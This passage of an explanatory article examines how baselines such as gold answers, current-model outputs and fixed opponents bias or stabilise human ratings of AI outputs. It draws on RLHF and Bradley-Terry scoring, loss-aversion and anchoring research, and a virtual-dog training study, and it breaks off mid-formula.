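# Reference points and anchoring effects when people compare AI outputs against a baseline

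## How a baseline enters human judgments of AI outputs

Developers use large numbers of human judgments of AI outputs to rank models and train new ones. A rater might pick the better of two answers to the same question, or give a synthetic voice a mark out of 100. Often the rater also has something to compare the output with, such as an expert's answer, the model's current output or their own attempt. A *baseline* is any output or answer against which a rater judges another output, whether or not the rater knows what it is. People tend to see outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, so the choice of baseline could plausibly change the judgment. A baseline could also make judgments more consistent, which is usually why developers add one.

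### One rating task, four baselines

Take the question "Why does bread go stale faster in the fridge?" and two answers to it.

- Answer A: "After baking, the starch in bread slowly recrystallises and the crumb turns firm. This happens fastest just above freezing, so a fridge speeds it up."
- Answer B: "The cold air dries the loaf out, and the starch hardens too. Keep bread in a bag on the counter for two or three days, or slice it and freeze it."

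A gives the correct cause. B overemphasizes drying, since bread goes stale in a sealed bag too, but it includes advice on what to do with the loaf. Sensible people could prefer either.

Without a baseline, the rater has only the question and the two answers. The rater can still compare the answers with each other, but has to decide what a good answer contains. For example, someone curious about bread picks A, but someone who has a loaf to store may well pick B.

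Suppose the developer adds a gold answer, a human-written or human-approved answer that the developer treats as correct or as the standard of quality. If a food chemist wrote it, it would cover starch crystals and little else, as A does. If a baker wrote it, it would warn against the fridge and recommend the freezer, as B does. Both gold answers would be correct, but the first would steer raters towards A and the second towards B. *Reference bias* means giving an output more credit for resembling the gold answer than its quality warrants. But a gold answer can also help a rater who knows nothing about starch see that B has the cause partly wrong.

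A developer about to update a model might instead show the rater the model's current answer and ask whether A or B improves on it more. Suppose the current answer is "The fridge dries it out." A corrects the mistake, while B partly repeats it and adds advice. If the current answer already explained starch well, A would add nothing and B would look like the improvement.

The rater's own answer is a different kind of baseline because it varies from rater to rater. Someone who wrote "the cold dries it out" before seeing the pair will find that B agrees with them and A contradicts them. A rater who remembered the role of starch will find the reverse.

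When there are many models to rank, a developer can compare each one with a fixed competitor. The developer picks one model as the competitor, takes its answer to the bread question, and asks a rater to compare A with that answer and then B with it, but never A with B. Each model's *win rate* is the share of comparisons it wins against that competitor. If the competitor's answer gives both the right cause and the storage advice, A and B may both lose, and the developer then can't tell from the bread question which of the two is better.

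Real procedures mix these. Arena-Hard-Auto, an automated benchmark for chat models, uses a *language-model judge*, a language model that takes the place of a human rater. According to *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), the judge first writes its own answer to the prompt, then compares the model's response with that of a fixed, strong baseline model. It makes the comparison twice, swapping the order to control for any tendency to favour whichever response comes first. The judge therefore has two baselines, its own answer and the fixed model's response. Swapping the order doesn't separate their influence, which would require changing one while keeping the other the same.

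### How comparisons become a training signal

A preference between two answers about bread can affect more than those two answers, because developers train models on such preferences through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three basic steps: train a language model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. The language model's *policy* is its current behaviour, which training changes. Formally, it is a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt.

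The basic unit of data is the *pairwise comparison*, a judgment of which of two outputs is better. Developers collect comparisons partly because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Raters often mark how strongly they prefer the better output, on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale with no tie option. But Lambert notes that developers have commonly reduced these ratings to a winner and a loser before training on them.

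To get from winners and losers to scores, they use the *Bradley-Terry model*. Give every answer a score s. The chance that answer a beats answer b is then

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(s_b − s_a))

With equal scores, a wins half the time. With a one-point lead, a wins about 73% of the time, and with a two-point lead, about 88%. The idea is much older than language models. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Bradley Terry model* cites a 1952 paper by R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry in *Biometrika*. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley names food technology, marketing research and sport as the main areas of application.

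A *reward model* produces these scores for answers that no human has rated. Developers usually build one from a language model by replacing its final layer with one that outputs a single number. During training, the reward model scores both answers in a pair, and the penalty for each pair is −log P(chosen beats rejected). The penalty is about 0.31 if the chosen answer scores one point higher than the rejected one, and about 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Training adjusts the model to reduce this penalty. Once the reward model fits the comparisons well enough, the policy generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser makes high-scoring answers more likely. The summary of this method in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) also includes a penalty for moving too far from a saved "reference policy". This policy is not a baseline in the sense used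 here, since no rater judges anything against it.

The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding five points to every answer's score changes no probability, so comparisons cannot show where zero lies. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's book, explains that developers therefore either set zero by convention or treat the scores only as a ranking. One way to set zero is to measure every score from a baseline answer.

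In the formula, the chance of winning depends only on s_a and s_b, not on anything else the rater saw, such as a baseline. Suppose the baker's gold answer pushes raters towards B. The fitting procedure has no term for the gold answer, so it can only account for this effect by raising B's score, which also raises the scores of answers that resemble B. The reward model then scores storage tips above a correct cause, and the policy learns to produce storage tips for people who never saw the baker's answer.

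Lambert stresses that the answer a rater chooses is often just better than the alternatives shown, and that every answer may be wrong. The alternatives tend to come from the model being trained or a closely related one, because developers find that such data works best. A rater may therefore be comparing a new output with the current model's answer without being told.

The formula also places every answer on a single scale. If a beats b 73% of the time and b beats c 73% of the time, the formula implies that a beats c 88% of the time. This strong form of transitivity lets evaluators rank two models that have each been compared only with the same third model. Whether human preferences satisfy it is an empirical question.

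### Three meanings of "anchor"

The literature on baselines uses "anchor" for three unrelated things, so readers can easily mistake a finding about one for a finding about another.

In psychology, an anchor is a value that pulls an estimate toward it. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) describe people who estimate a quantity by starting from an initial value and adjusting it. They typically adjust too little, so their estimates stay too close to the initial value, and different initial values lead to different estimates. For example, a rater who would otherwise have given Answer A seven out of ten might give it five after hearing that a colleague gave it four.

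In audio engineering, an anchor is a sample with a known defect. The International Telecommunication Union's *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015) defines a listening test called MUSHRA, in which listeners rate several versions of the same recording from 0 to 100. Two of these are unlabelled anchors that give the scale fixed points, one with the frequencies above 3.5 kHz filtered out and the other with those above 7 kHz filtered out. The standard attributes "stable use of the subjective rating scale" to anchors but also warns that they can affect the results. It says that anyone who designs a new anchor should check that the systems under test rank in much the same order as they do with the standard anchors.

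In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) use "anchor" to mean the one model against which a benchmark compares all the others. Benchmarks use an anchor to reduce the number of comparisons. Comparing every pair of 22 models takes 231 comparisons per prompt, whereas comparing 21 of them with the remaining one takes 21.

From here on, *anchoring* means only the psychological effect in which a judgment moves towards a value or answer seen beforehand. When an output looks worse because it is shown beside a good one, that is a *contrast effect*. The spoiled recordings are *calibration samples*, and the model that every other model is compared with is a *fixed opponent*. These have separate names because a calibration sample might not shift anyone's estimate, and a fixed opponent might not help calibrate a scale.

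### Bias, agreement and accuracy

Here, a baseline *biases* a comparison if changing the baseline, while keeping the outputs, instructions and pool of raters the same, changes which output wins. A gold answer that lowers the scores of both A and B by two marks does not count as bias, because it leaves their order unchanged, and the order is what a ranking reports and what most reward models learn from. A changed verdict counts as bias even if the new verdict is better, as when a gold answer teaches a rater some chemistry and the rater correctly switches from B to A.

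A baseline *stabilises* judgments if it raises agreement between raters, or between the same rater's verdicts on different occasions. This agreement is a form of *reliability*, while *validity* is agreement with the quality one meant to measure. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) explain in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that random error, which makes repeated measurements differ, reduces reliability, and systematic error reduces validity. *SPHERE* (2025), a checklist for evaluating systems that people and AI use together, counts consistency across different versions of an evaluation as a further dimension of reliability. By that standard, if a baseline changes which output wins, the evaluation is unreliable across versions, even if the raters within each version agree perfectly.

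An invented example shows how a baseline can make raters' judgments both more biased and more stable. Two raters compare answers from models A and B to eight questions with no baseline. Once enough time has passed for them to forget their verdicts, they compare the same pairs again with a gold answer beside each one. In this example, we know which answer in each pair is better.

| Question | Better answer | Rater 1, no baseline | Rater 2, no baseline | Rater 1, gold answer | Rater 2, gold answer |
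|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A | A |
| 2 | A | A | B | B | B |
| 3 | A | A | A | B | B |
| 4 | A | B | A | B | B |
| 5 | A | A | A | A | B |
| 6 | B | B | B | B | B |
| 7 | B | B | B | B | B |
| 8 | B | A | B | B | B |

The raters agree on five of the eight questions without a baseline and on seven with the gold answers. Some of that agreement could be luck, since two people who nearly always say "B" will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, one of the measures reviewed in *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), allows for this. It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement expected by chance from how often each rater gives each verdict, and divides the result by its largest possible value. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it rises from 0.25 to 0.60, so the gold answers have stabilised the judgments by either measure.

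The winner also changed, with A taking nine of the sixteen verdicts without a baseline and three with one. The raters became less accurate, dropping from thirteen correct verdicts to nine. Perhaps the baker wrote all eight gold answers and both raters rewarded whatever sounded like the baker.

The gold answers change the kind of mistakes raters make as well as the number. Without a baseline, the raters never err on the same question, so a larger panel would probably outvote the individual errors. With the gold answers, both raters get questions 2, 3 and 4 wrong, and adding more people who rely on the same answers would only make the wrong result look more certain. Lambert offers a similar rule of thumb about human and machine raters, that human preference data have high noise and low bias, while preferences from a language model have low noise and high bias. He estimates that a human preference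 costs a dollar or more and a machine preference less than a cent, so developers have good reason to accept the trade-off, but high agreement among machine judges deserves the same suspicion as the agreement in the last two columns of the table.

If a chemist had written the gold answers, accuracy might just as easily have risen with agreement, and the agreement figures alone would look the same. Telling these cases apart requires evidence from outside the ratings, so James recommends reporting agreement alongside comparisons with external references or examples of ambiguous cases. Evaluators also need to state what the verdicts are supposed to measure. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes validity as a property of how scores are interpreted and used, not of the test itself. Verdicts based on the baker's gold answers may be an excellent measure of which model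 writes more like the baker, but a developer would be wrong to read them as a measure of which model answers better.

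## What psychology has found about reference points and anchors

Standard economic theory assumes that people's preferences don't depend on where they start. Someone who prefers tea to coffee should prefer it whichever cup they are already holding. If raters worked this way, a baseline could inform them about the outputs but couldn't change what they want from an answer. In *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1991) pointed to experiments in which changing the starting point often reversed people's preferences, and proposed a theory to explain why.

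### Gains and losses from a reference point

In this theory, people judge an option by how far it lies above or below a *reference point*, and they give more weight to falling short of that point than to exceeding it by the same amount, a tendency called *loss aversion*. "Riskless" means that the chooser knows what each option contains, as a rater does with two answers on the screen.

Take an option that scores x on some attribute, and a reference point that scores r on it. Let u be a function that turns scores into value. In the simplest version of the theory, the attribute contributes

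- u(x) − u(r) if x is at least as high as r
- λ × (u(x) − u(r)) if x is lower than r

The option's value is the sum of these contributions over all its attributes. The number λ (lambda) is greater than 1 and measures loss aversion. When λ is 2, one point below the reference point lowers the option's value as much as two points above would raise it.

Suppose a rater scores the two bread answers out of ten. Answer A gives the right cause in technical language, so it gets 8 for accuracy and 4 for clarity. Answer B gets 5 for accuracy and 8 for clarity. Let u(x) = x and λ = 2.

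| Reference point (accuracy, clarity) | Value of A | Value of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 12 | 13 | B |
| (8, 4), which is A itself | 0 | −2 | A |
| (5, 8), which is B itself | −5 | 0 | B |
| (10, 10) | −16 | −14 | B |
| (7, 3) | 2 | 1 | A |

A shortfall from the reference point counts double. If the reference point is (0, 0), B wins because it has one more point in total. If the reference point is A, B loses six for being three points less accurate and gains only four for being four points clearer. A neither gains nor loses, so A wins. If the reference point is (10, 10), both answers fall short on everything, so B wins by two points instead of one.

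The same reasoning holds for other scores. Every difference between the outputs counts once if both beat the baseline on every attribute, and λ times if both fall short on every attribute. The outputs rank in the same order either way, so neither kind of baseline can reverse the verdict in this model. But a baseline that shares one output's trade-off can reverse it. For example, an accurate but obscure gold answer turns B's lower accuracy into a loss, while A's obscurity counts little against it.

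The last row of the table shows that even a poor baseline can skew a comparison. An answer at (7, 3) is worse than A in both respects but more accurate than B, which is enough to make A win. Consumer researchers have similarly found that adding a brand that is clearly worse than one of two rivals can increase that rival's share of sales.

The guarantee about baselines that are better or worse than both answers on both attributes also depends on how value grows with distance from the reference point. Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's earlier account of risky choice, assumes that each additional point matters less the farther it is from the reference point. The working paper *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021) plots the curve that Tversky and Kahneman fitted in 1992, in which value grows as distance to the power 0.88. With that curve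 and a baseline of (4, 0), which is worse than both answers on both attributes, B still wins 7.23 to 6.77. If value grew as the square root of distance, A would win 4 to 3.83 from that baseline, though B would still win from (0, 0).

### Jobs, mugs and electricity

The experiment most similar to rating with a baseline in view asked participants to imagine that their part-time training job was about to end and that they had to choose between two new ones. One offered limited contact with other people and a 20-minute commute, while the other was moderately sociable but had a 60-minute commute. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991) report in *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias* that people's choices depended on the job that was ending. When that job was isolated with a ten-minute commute, 70% chose the nearer new job, compared with only 33% when it was very sociable with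 80 minutes of commuting a day.

Nobody could keep the training job, so it affected the choice only as a point of comparison, as a gold answer does. Each training job was better than the new jobs on one attribute and worse on the other. The same pattern appears in the bread example. With a baseline of (10, 2), A wins with a score of −2 against B's −4, and with a baseline of (3, 10), B wins with −2 against A's −7.

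Most of the other evidence concerns people who already own the thing that serves as their reference point. They tend to demand more money to give up an object than they would have paid to get it, a pattern that economists call the *endowment effect*. In an experiment at Cornell University, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler handed out 22 coffee mugs at random and let the owners sell them to classmates who had none. Since chance decided who got a mug, about half of the mugs, or 11, should have been sold in each round. In four rounds, students made only 4, 1, 2 and 2 trades. The median owner wouldn't accept less than $5.25, and the median buyer wouldn't pay more than $2.25 to $2.75. Confusion about the rules is an unlikely cause, because the same students had just traded tokens with a stated cash value, and the number of those trades was within one of the prediction.

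A further experiment, with 77 students at Simon Fraser University, showed that most of the gap between selling and buying prices came from the owners. Sellers received a mug and named the lowest price they would accept for it. Choosers received nothing and said, for each price, whether they would rather have a mug or the money. Both groups faced the same decision, since they would go home with either a mug or cash, but sellers had to give up a mug to get the cash, while choosers would gain whichever they picked. The median seller valued the mug at $7.12 and the median chooser at $3.12, close to the $2.87 that the median buyer would pay.

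Owning something can make people more likely to choose it without making them rate it as more attractive. Loewenstein and Kahneman gave pens to half of a class of 63 students and asked everyone to rank six possible gifts by attractiveness. The students then chose between a pen and two chocolate bars. Of those who already had a pen, 56% chose the pen, compared with 24% of the others, yet the owners hadn't rated pens as more attractive. In AI evaluation, a baseline might similarly change which output raters pick without changing the scores they give.

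People also tend to stick with an option because it is the current one, a tendency called *status quo bias*. In a survey of Californian electricity customers, one group had much more reliable service than the other. Each customer chose among six combinations of reliability and price, including their current service. In the high-reliability group, 60.2% ranked their current service first, and only 5.7% preferred the other group's service with a 30% discount. In the low-reliability group, 58.3% ranked their own service first, and only 5.8% would pay 30% more for the better one. These customers may have learned to live with power cuts, as Kahneman and colleagues acknowledge. That explanation doesn't work for a car insurance experiment in which researchers randomly varied only the default.

 

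When the default was a cheaper policy with a limited right to sue, 23% of participants paid extra for the full right. When the default included the full right, 53% kept it.

Unlike a mug owner, a rater who compares two model answers owns neither and usually can't choose the baseline. Kahneman and colleagues expect loss aversion mainly among people who own goods for their own use, not among shopkeepers who hold them for resale. The mug results may apply better to raters who have written their own answer, and a later section covers their tendency to overvalue it. The status quo results are more relevant when a rater decides whether a new output should replace the current model's.

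### How much more do losses weigh?

The effect a baseline can have on a verdict depends on λ. When A is the reference point in the bread example, A's value is 0 and B's is 4 − 3λ, so A is preferred only if λ is above 4/3, or about 1.33. Researchers disagree about whether λ is usually that high.

The best-known estimate of loss aversion (λ), 2.25, is the median for 25 graduate students whom Tversky and Kahneman studied in 1992. In their published meta-analysis, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. They left out studies of buying and selling prices, such as the mug experiments, unless the researchers had set out to estimate λ.

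Other meta-analyses found lower figures. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart reanalysed the raw data behind 19 estimates from experiments with gambles and got 1.31, which is just too low for A to win. Neumann and Böckenholt studied how consumers choose between brands, which is closer to a rater's task because brands also differ on several attributes at once. Their basic estimate was 1.49, which rose to 1.73 when they accounted for differences between studies. They found less loss aversion when the reference point was external, meaning it came from the choice situation and not from the buyer's memory. A baseline on a rater's screen is also external.

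Critics doubt that small losses get any extra weight. In *Acceptable losses*, a 2018 review, Eldad Yechiam of the Technion argues that early studies found extra weight on very large losses but often not on smaller ones, and that proponents of loss aversion read too much into those studies. Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues defended loss aversion in *Moderating Loss Aversion* (2020). They offered people coin tosses that could win them six euros or lose them two to seven euros, along with hypothetical investments. Average λ was above 1 in every study and above 2.25 in most.

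In *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, Zeif and Yechiam (2022) argue that the choice of bets inflated these figures. In one list, every bet offered an even chance of winning $100 or losing $10, $25, $50 or $100. To calculate a person's λ, the researchers divided the gain by the smallest loss the person refused to risk. Someone who refused every bet got a λ of 10, and someone who accepted them all got 0. A person who answered at random would average 3.47 and look strongly loss averse.

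With the original bets, only 22.8% of Zeif and Yechiam's participants accepted an even chance of winning or losing the same small sum. When the researchers used losses that ranged equally far above and below the gain, and showed the bets in random order, 50.7% accepted, and the average λ was 0.92. Across five studies of this kind with 2,001 participants, they found no loss aversion for small sums, very little for losses averaging $40 (λ = 1.16) and a moderate amount for sums such as $100 (λ = 1.54). The endowment effect appeared even where loss aversion didn't, and the two were only weakly correlated.

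Inertia might explain why people keep their mugs if loss aversion doesn't. According to Undark's *Among Social Scientists, a Vigorous Debate Over Loss Aversion* (2021), the researcher David Gal came to suspect that most participants didn't care enough to trade. Inertia could affect a rater who can keep the current model's answer, but it gives no reason to favour either of two new outputs. It also poorly explains the job experiment, because nobody in it could keep their existing job.

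The job experiment is therefore still good evidence that a lopsided reference point can reverse a choice, whether or not the mug findings hold up. The effect's likely strength in raters is less clear. Raters usually judge on someone else's behalf and lose nothing if an answer is bad, so λ = 2 is probably too high for them. Some developers have nevertheless used prospect theory to build a training loss, described in the section on rewards measured from a reference answer.

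### Numbers that pull estimates

In the job and electricity studies, people chose between options, as raters do in a pairwise comparison. In anchoring studies, people usually give a number, such as a length, a price or a score. The anchoring results apply directly to raters who score outputs out of ten, but applying them to raters who choose the better output requires further assumptions.

In a typical anchoring study, participants first say whether a quantity is more or less than a given value, the anchor, and then estimate the quantity. The LessWrong post *is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias* describes a 1995 experiment in which Jacowitz and Kahneman asked 156 Berkeley students about 15 quantities. For one of these, a length, the median estimate was 800 miles without an anchor, 300 miles after a low anchor and 1,500 miles after a high one. The Many Labs project later gave about 5,000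 people four estimation problems and also found anchoring.

Schley and Weingarten, in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, collected 2,601 effect sizes, of which 1,280 compare high anchors with low ones. The average effect was a Hedges' g of 0.825, which means that the average estimates of the high-anchor and low-anchor groups differed by 0.825 standard deviations. If estimates follow a bell curve, the average person in the high-anchor group gives a higher estimate than about 80% of the low-anchor group. The effect stayed large after the researchers corrected for publication bias. But results varied widely, and about 94% of that variation reflects real differences between studies rather than sampling error.

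Anchoring was weaker or absent when people merely saw a number, such as one in the corner of a page, without comparing it with the quantity they were estimating. It was also weaker when the anchor measured something different from the estimate, when the anchor was random, and when participants had an incentive to be accurate, and debiasing measures reduced it too.

These are comparisons between studies, though, and studies that pay for accuracy may differ from others in many ways. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* reports a preregistered experiment with 1,968 participants that varied such factors directly. Incentives had little or no effect. Less informative anchors and debiasing reduced anchoring, while extreme anchors and a distracting mental task increased it. People who felt they knew more about the subject moved less towards the anchor. *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier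 preprint that combines the meta-analysis with this experiment, also notes that the two disagree about incentives.

A colleague's mark is likely to be a strong anchor for a rater. It is on the same scale as the rater's own mark, and it looks informative because the colleague has presumably read the answer. Paying raters for accuracy may not reduce the effect much. An unrelated number on the screen, such as the answer's position in the queue, is much less of a concern.

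Whether arbitrary numbers affect what people will pay is less certain. In 2003, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked 55 business students whether they would buy various products at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with higher digits offered more. A Swedish replication found a similar effect, but two others, in which participants saw the experimenters roll dice to set the anchor, found no effect. Those two also asked for selling prices instead of buying prices, so the dice may not explain the difference. In a broader meta-analysis of buying and selling prices, Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2021) found weaker effects than the classic experiments suggested.

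The LessWrong post takes a more charitable view of anchoring, in which people may reasonably assume that a number in a question is a clue to the answer. This assumption makes estimates worse in the experiments because the researchers choose anchors far from the truth, but an anchor close to the truth would improve them. Seeing a careful colleague's mark could likewise improve a rater's judgment, although the two raters' agreement would then be weaker evidence that either is right.

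Strong anchoring doesn't always change which output wins. Suppose a rater would give output A a 7 and output B a 6 without an anchor, and that an anchor moves each score 30% of the way towards itself. If the rater sees a 4 before scoring both outputs, A gets 6.1 and B gets 5.4, so the gap shrinks but A still wins. If the rater sees a 3 before scoring A and an 8 before scoring B, A gets 5.8 and B gets 6.6, so the different anchors reverse the order. A shared anchor would reverse it only if it moved one output's score much more strongly than the other's.

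### Why anchors work

Psychologists still disagree about what causes anchoring, and the explanations have different implications for pairwise comparisons. Tversky and Kahneman originally proposed that people adjust too little from an anchor. If so, people with less time to adjust should give answers closer to it. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues tested this prediction in four studies with 898 participants and didn't find the effect (*Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, 2025). They recommend discarding the current version of the model, but still consider adjustment the most promising basis for a new one.

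According to a rival account, selective accessibility, comparing a quantity with an anchor brings to mind facts that fit the anchor. A rater who wonders whether A deserves a 4 might think of its jargon and forget its correct chemistry. This would affect pairwise comparisons too, because the rater would still have the jargon in mind when choosing between A and B. But Harris and colleagues reported in 2019 that they couldn't replicate a key result of the theory. The results in *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* also fit selective accessibility less well than they fit either adjustment or the idea that anchors have more influence when people's own estimates are noisy.

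According to Frederick and Mochon's scale distortion theory, an anchor changes how raters use the response scale, not their opinion of the answer. After a score of 4, a 7 seems higher than it did before, so a rater gives a lower number to an answer of the same perceived quality. If the theory is right, anchoring should largely disappear when raters choose between two answers instead of scoring them.

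Röseler and colleagues have some evidence that the response format matters. Anchoring disappeared in the two studies where participants used a visual scale or chose between two alternatives instead of typing a number. This is encouraging for pairwise comparison, but the researchers changed the format to allow faster responses, not to study preferences between pieces of writing. A colleague's opinion of A could still influence a choice between A and B.

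### When a comparison pushes judgments away

Psychologists use *assimilation* to mean any shift of a judgment towards something the person has already seen, whether or not a number is involved. A contrast effect is a shift away from it, and the same baseline could produce either.

Schwarz and Bless proposed in 1992 that people's judgments move towards something they have already seen if they treat it as part of what they are judging, and away from it if they treat it as a separate standard. For example, a rater might read an excellent answer about yeast and then a mediocre one about stale bread. The rater may score the bread answer more generously if they know that both answers come from the same model, but more harshly if they take the yeast answer as showing what a competitor can do.

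As with anchoring, the effect of contrast on a ranking depends on whether both outputs are shown beside the same answer. If A appears beside an excellent answer and B beside a weak one, B gains an unfair advantage. If A and B appear only beside each other, contrast may make the better one look even better, which affects how strongly the rater prefers it but not which one they prefer.

Contrast can also affect choices directly by changing how people see a trade-off. Consumer research suggests that a trade-off looks better or worse depending on the ones people have recently seen, which act as an unintended baseline. For example, choosing output B over output A might mean giving up three points of accuracy for four of clarity. If earlier pairs offered the same gain in clarity for only one point of accuracy, B looks worse by comparison, and the rater is more likely to choose A.

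### Which answer the rater compares with which

People can answer "How does A compare with B?" differently from "How does B compare with A?" In 1977, Amos Tversky proposed that people judge similarity by matching features. Shared features make two things seem more alike, and features that only one of them has make them seem less alike. When people compare A with B, A is the subject and B is the *referent*, and the subject's unique features count for more than the referent's. This is why people can find North Korea more similar to China than China is to North Korea.

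Houston, Sherman and Baker extended the idea to preferences in 1989. When people compare two options, the features that both share cancel out, and the unique features of the subject influence the preference more than those of the referent. People who see two options in turn tend to compare the second with the first, so the second becomes the subject. *CHOOSING THE HARD WAY* (Chang, 2024), a thesis on feature matching, summarises the finding that people's preferences between objectively similar items depend on the order in which they see them and on whether the unique features are good or bad.

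Both bread answers mention starch, so that feature cancels. Suppose a rater values A's correct explanation and B's storage advice at three points each, but gives half weight to the unique features of the referent, the answer read first. If the rater reads A first and then asks how B compares, B comes out ahead by 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 points. In the opposite order, A comes out ahead by the same amount. If the unique features were faults worth −3 points each, the second answer would lose by 1.5 points, so the effect is not a general preference for the second answer.

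Mantel and Kardes (1999) explain that this happens when people compare options attribute by attribute. They check each feature of the subject against the referent but don't do the reverse, so they overlook features that only the referent has. People who compare overall impressions have less reason to make this mistake. The wording of the question can also set the direction of comparison. According to Yamagishi and Miyamoto, Dunning and Parpal found that people see a bigger difference when they judge how much more of an outcome something produces than when they judge how much less its alternative produces. Dunning and Parpal also attributed this to people concentrating on the subject of the comparison.

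Developers can cancel much of this effect by showing each pair in both orders, if the order determines which output is the subject of the comparison. This may not work when the instruction is "Does this output improve on the baseline?", because the output is then the subject wherever it appears on the screen.

When an output lacks something good that the baseline has, the direction of comparison can reduce the penalty for the omission, while loss aversion can increase it. Suppose a rater compares two outputs with the same baseline. One adds a feature worth four points but lacks another worth four, and the other adds a feature worth one point and lacks nothing. With equal weights, they score 0 and 1. If the direction of comparison leads the rater to give half weight to what only the baseline has, they score 2 and 1, so the first output wins. With loss aversion at λ = 2, they score −4 and 1,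 so the second wins.

Which effect occurs may depend on how the task presents the attributes. In the job experiment, a table listed the social contact and commuting time of every job, so participants could easily see what they would lose. Someone comparing two pieces of prose has no such table and could easily miss that one lacks a useful warning. In *Reasons for the Referent*, Hodges asked students to list reasons for their feelings about two student-government candidates or two college courses before rating them, and this reduced the direction-of-comparison effect. A checklist might do the same for raters, but it could also increase the influence of loss aversion by making it easier to see what an output lacks compared with the baseline.

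## Trainers who judge a learner against its earlier behaviour

Someone who trains a program over several rounds can use their memory of its earlier behaviour as a baseline, and may praise a mediocre attempt because the last one was worse. Researchers who built programs to learn from human feedback had commonly assumed that a rating depends only on how good the action is. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested that assumption with a virtual dog.

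### The same step from three different dogs

The researchers recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to teach a dog to cross a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green squares. They told each participant that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed examples of each kind of behaviour. A bad dog walked straight over the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour that began with a step to the left, and a good dog took the shortest route that avoided them.

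After every step, the participant rated the dog on a slider from −50 to 50, labelled with punishments such as scolding and a mild electric shock and rewards such as praise and treats. Zero meant "Do Nothing". Each dog made three trips. On the first two it behaved as described, and on the third every dog took the alright route, whatever feedback it had received. The researchers compared the ratings of the first step of the third trip, which was identical in all three groups.

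| Dog's first two trips | Mean rating | Median | Standard deviation | Do ratings centre on zero? (Wilcoxon signed-rank test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 | Z = 1.71, p < 0.05, one-sided |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 | Z = −3.15, p < 0.01, two-sided |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 | Z = −2.33, p < 0.05, one-sided |

Most participants rewarded the step if the dog had been bad and punished it if the dog had been alright or good. Responses differed across the three groups overall (Kruskal-Wallis test, p < 0.01). In pairwise Mann-Whitney tests, corrected for multiple comparisons, the bad group differed from each of the others (p < 0.01), but the alright and good groups did not differ significantly.

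The paper gives no sample sizes, but its means, standard deviations and Z values suggest roughly 15 to 20 people per group, which is small. The people with bad dogs also disagreed among themselves. Their median is far above their mean, so a minority must have punished the step heavily.

Earlier researchers had noticed that trainers praise a learner less as it improves, but this could be because trainers get tired. Tiredness can't easily explain why people punish a step from one dog and reward the same step from another.

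### Feedback as an advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues model this kind of feedback with the *advantage function*, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total future reward the learner can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the total it can expect if the policy also chooses the action in s, so V is the average of Q over all actions, weighted by how often the policy picks each one. The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), is positive if the action is better than what the learner usually does in that situation and negative if it is worse.

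MacGlashan and colleagues use a case with three possible actions to show that the same action can earn praise at first and punishment later. The dog's three routes can serve as those actions if each choice of route counts as a single action, with assumed values of 0 for walking over the green, 6 for the detour and 10 for the shortest route.

| What the dog usually does | V | Advantage of walking over the green | Advantage of the detour | Advantage of the shortest route |
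|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks over the green | 0 | 0 | +6 | +10 |
| Takes the detour | 6 | −6 | 0 | +4 |
| Takes the shortest route | 10 | −10 | −4 | 0 |

The detour is worth 6 in every row, but its advantage drops gradually from +6 to −4 as the dog improves. If the dog takes the shortest route with probability p and otherwise walks over the green, V is 10p and the advantage of the detour is 6 − 10p. The trainer should stop praising the detour and start punishing it once p passes 0.6. Praise for the shortest route should also fade, since its advantage is 10 − 10p, which reaches zero when the dog always takes that route. Animal trainers learn to make both changes deliberately.

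Within any row, the trainer subtracts the same V from each of the three routes, so their order and the differences between their ratings stay the same. The baseline therefore doesn't bias the trainer's choice between routes. But comparing ratings from different rows can reverse the order. A bad dog gets +6 for the detour, while an alright dog gets only +4 for the shortest route, even though the shortest route is better.

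### How a learner can use these ratings, or misuse them

COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, is the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues designed for feedback of this kind. In an ordinary actor-critic algorithm, one component chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates their advantage. COACH puts the human in the critic's place. After each action it changes the policy's parameters θ by

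Δθ = α × f × ∇ log π(s, a)

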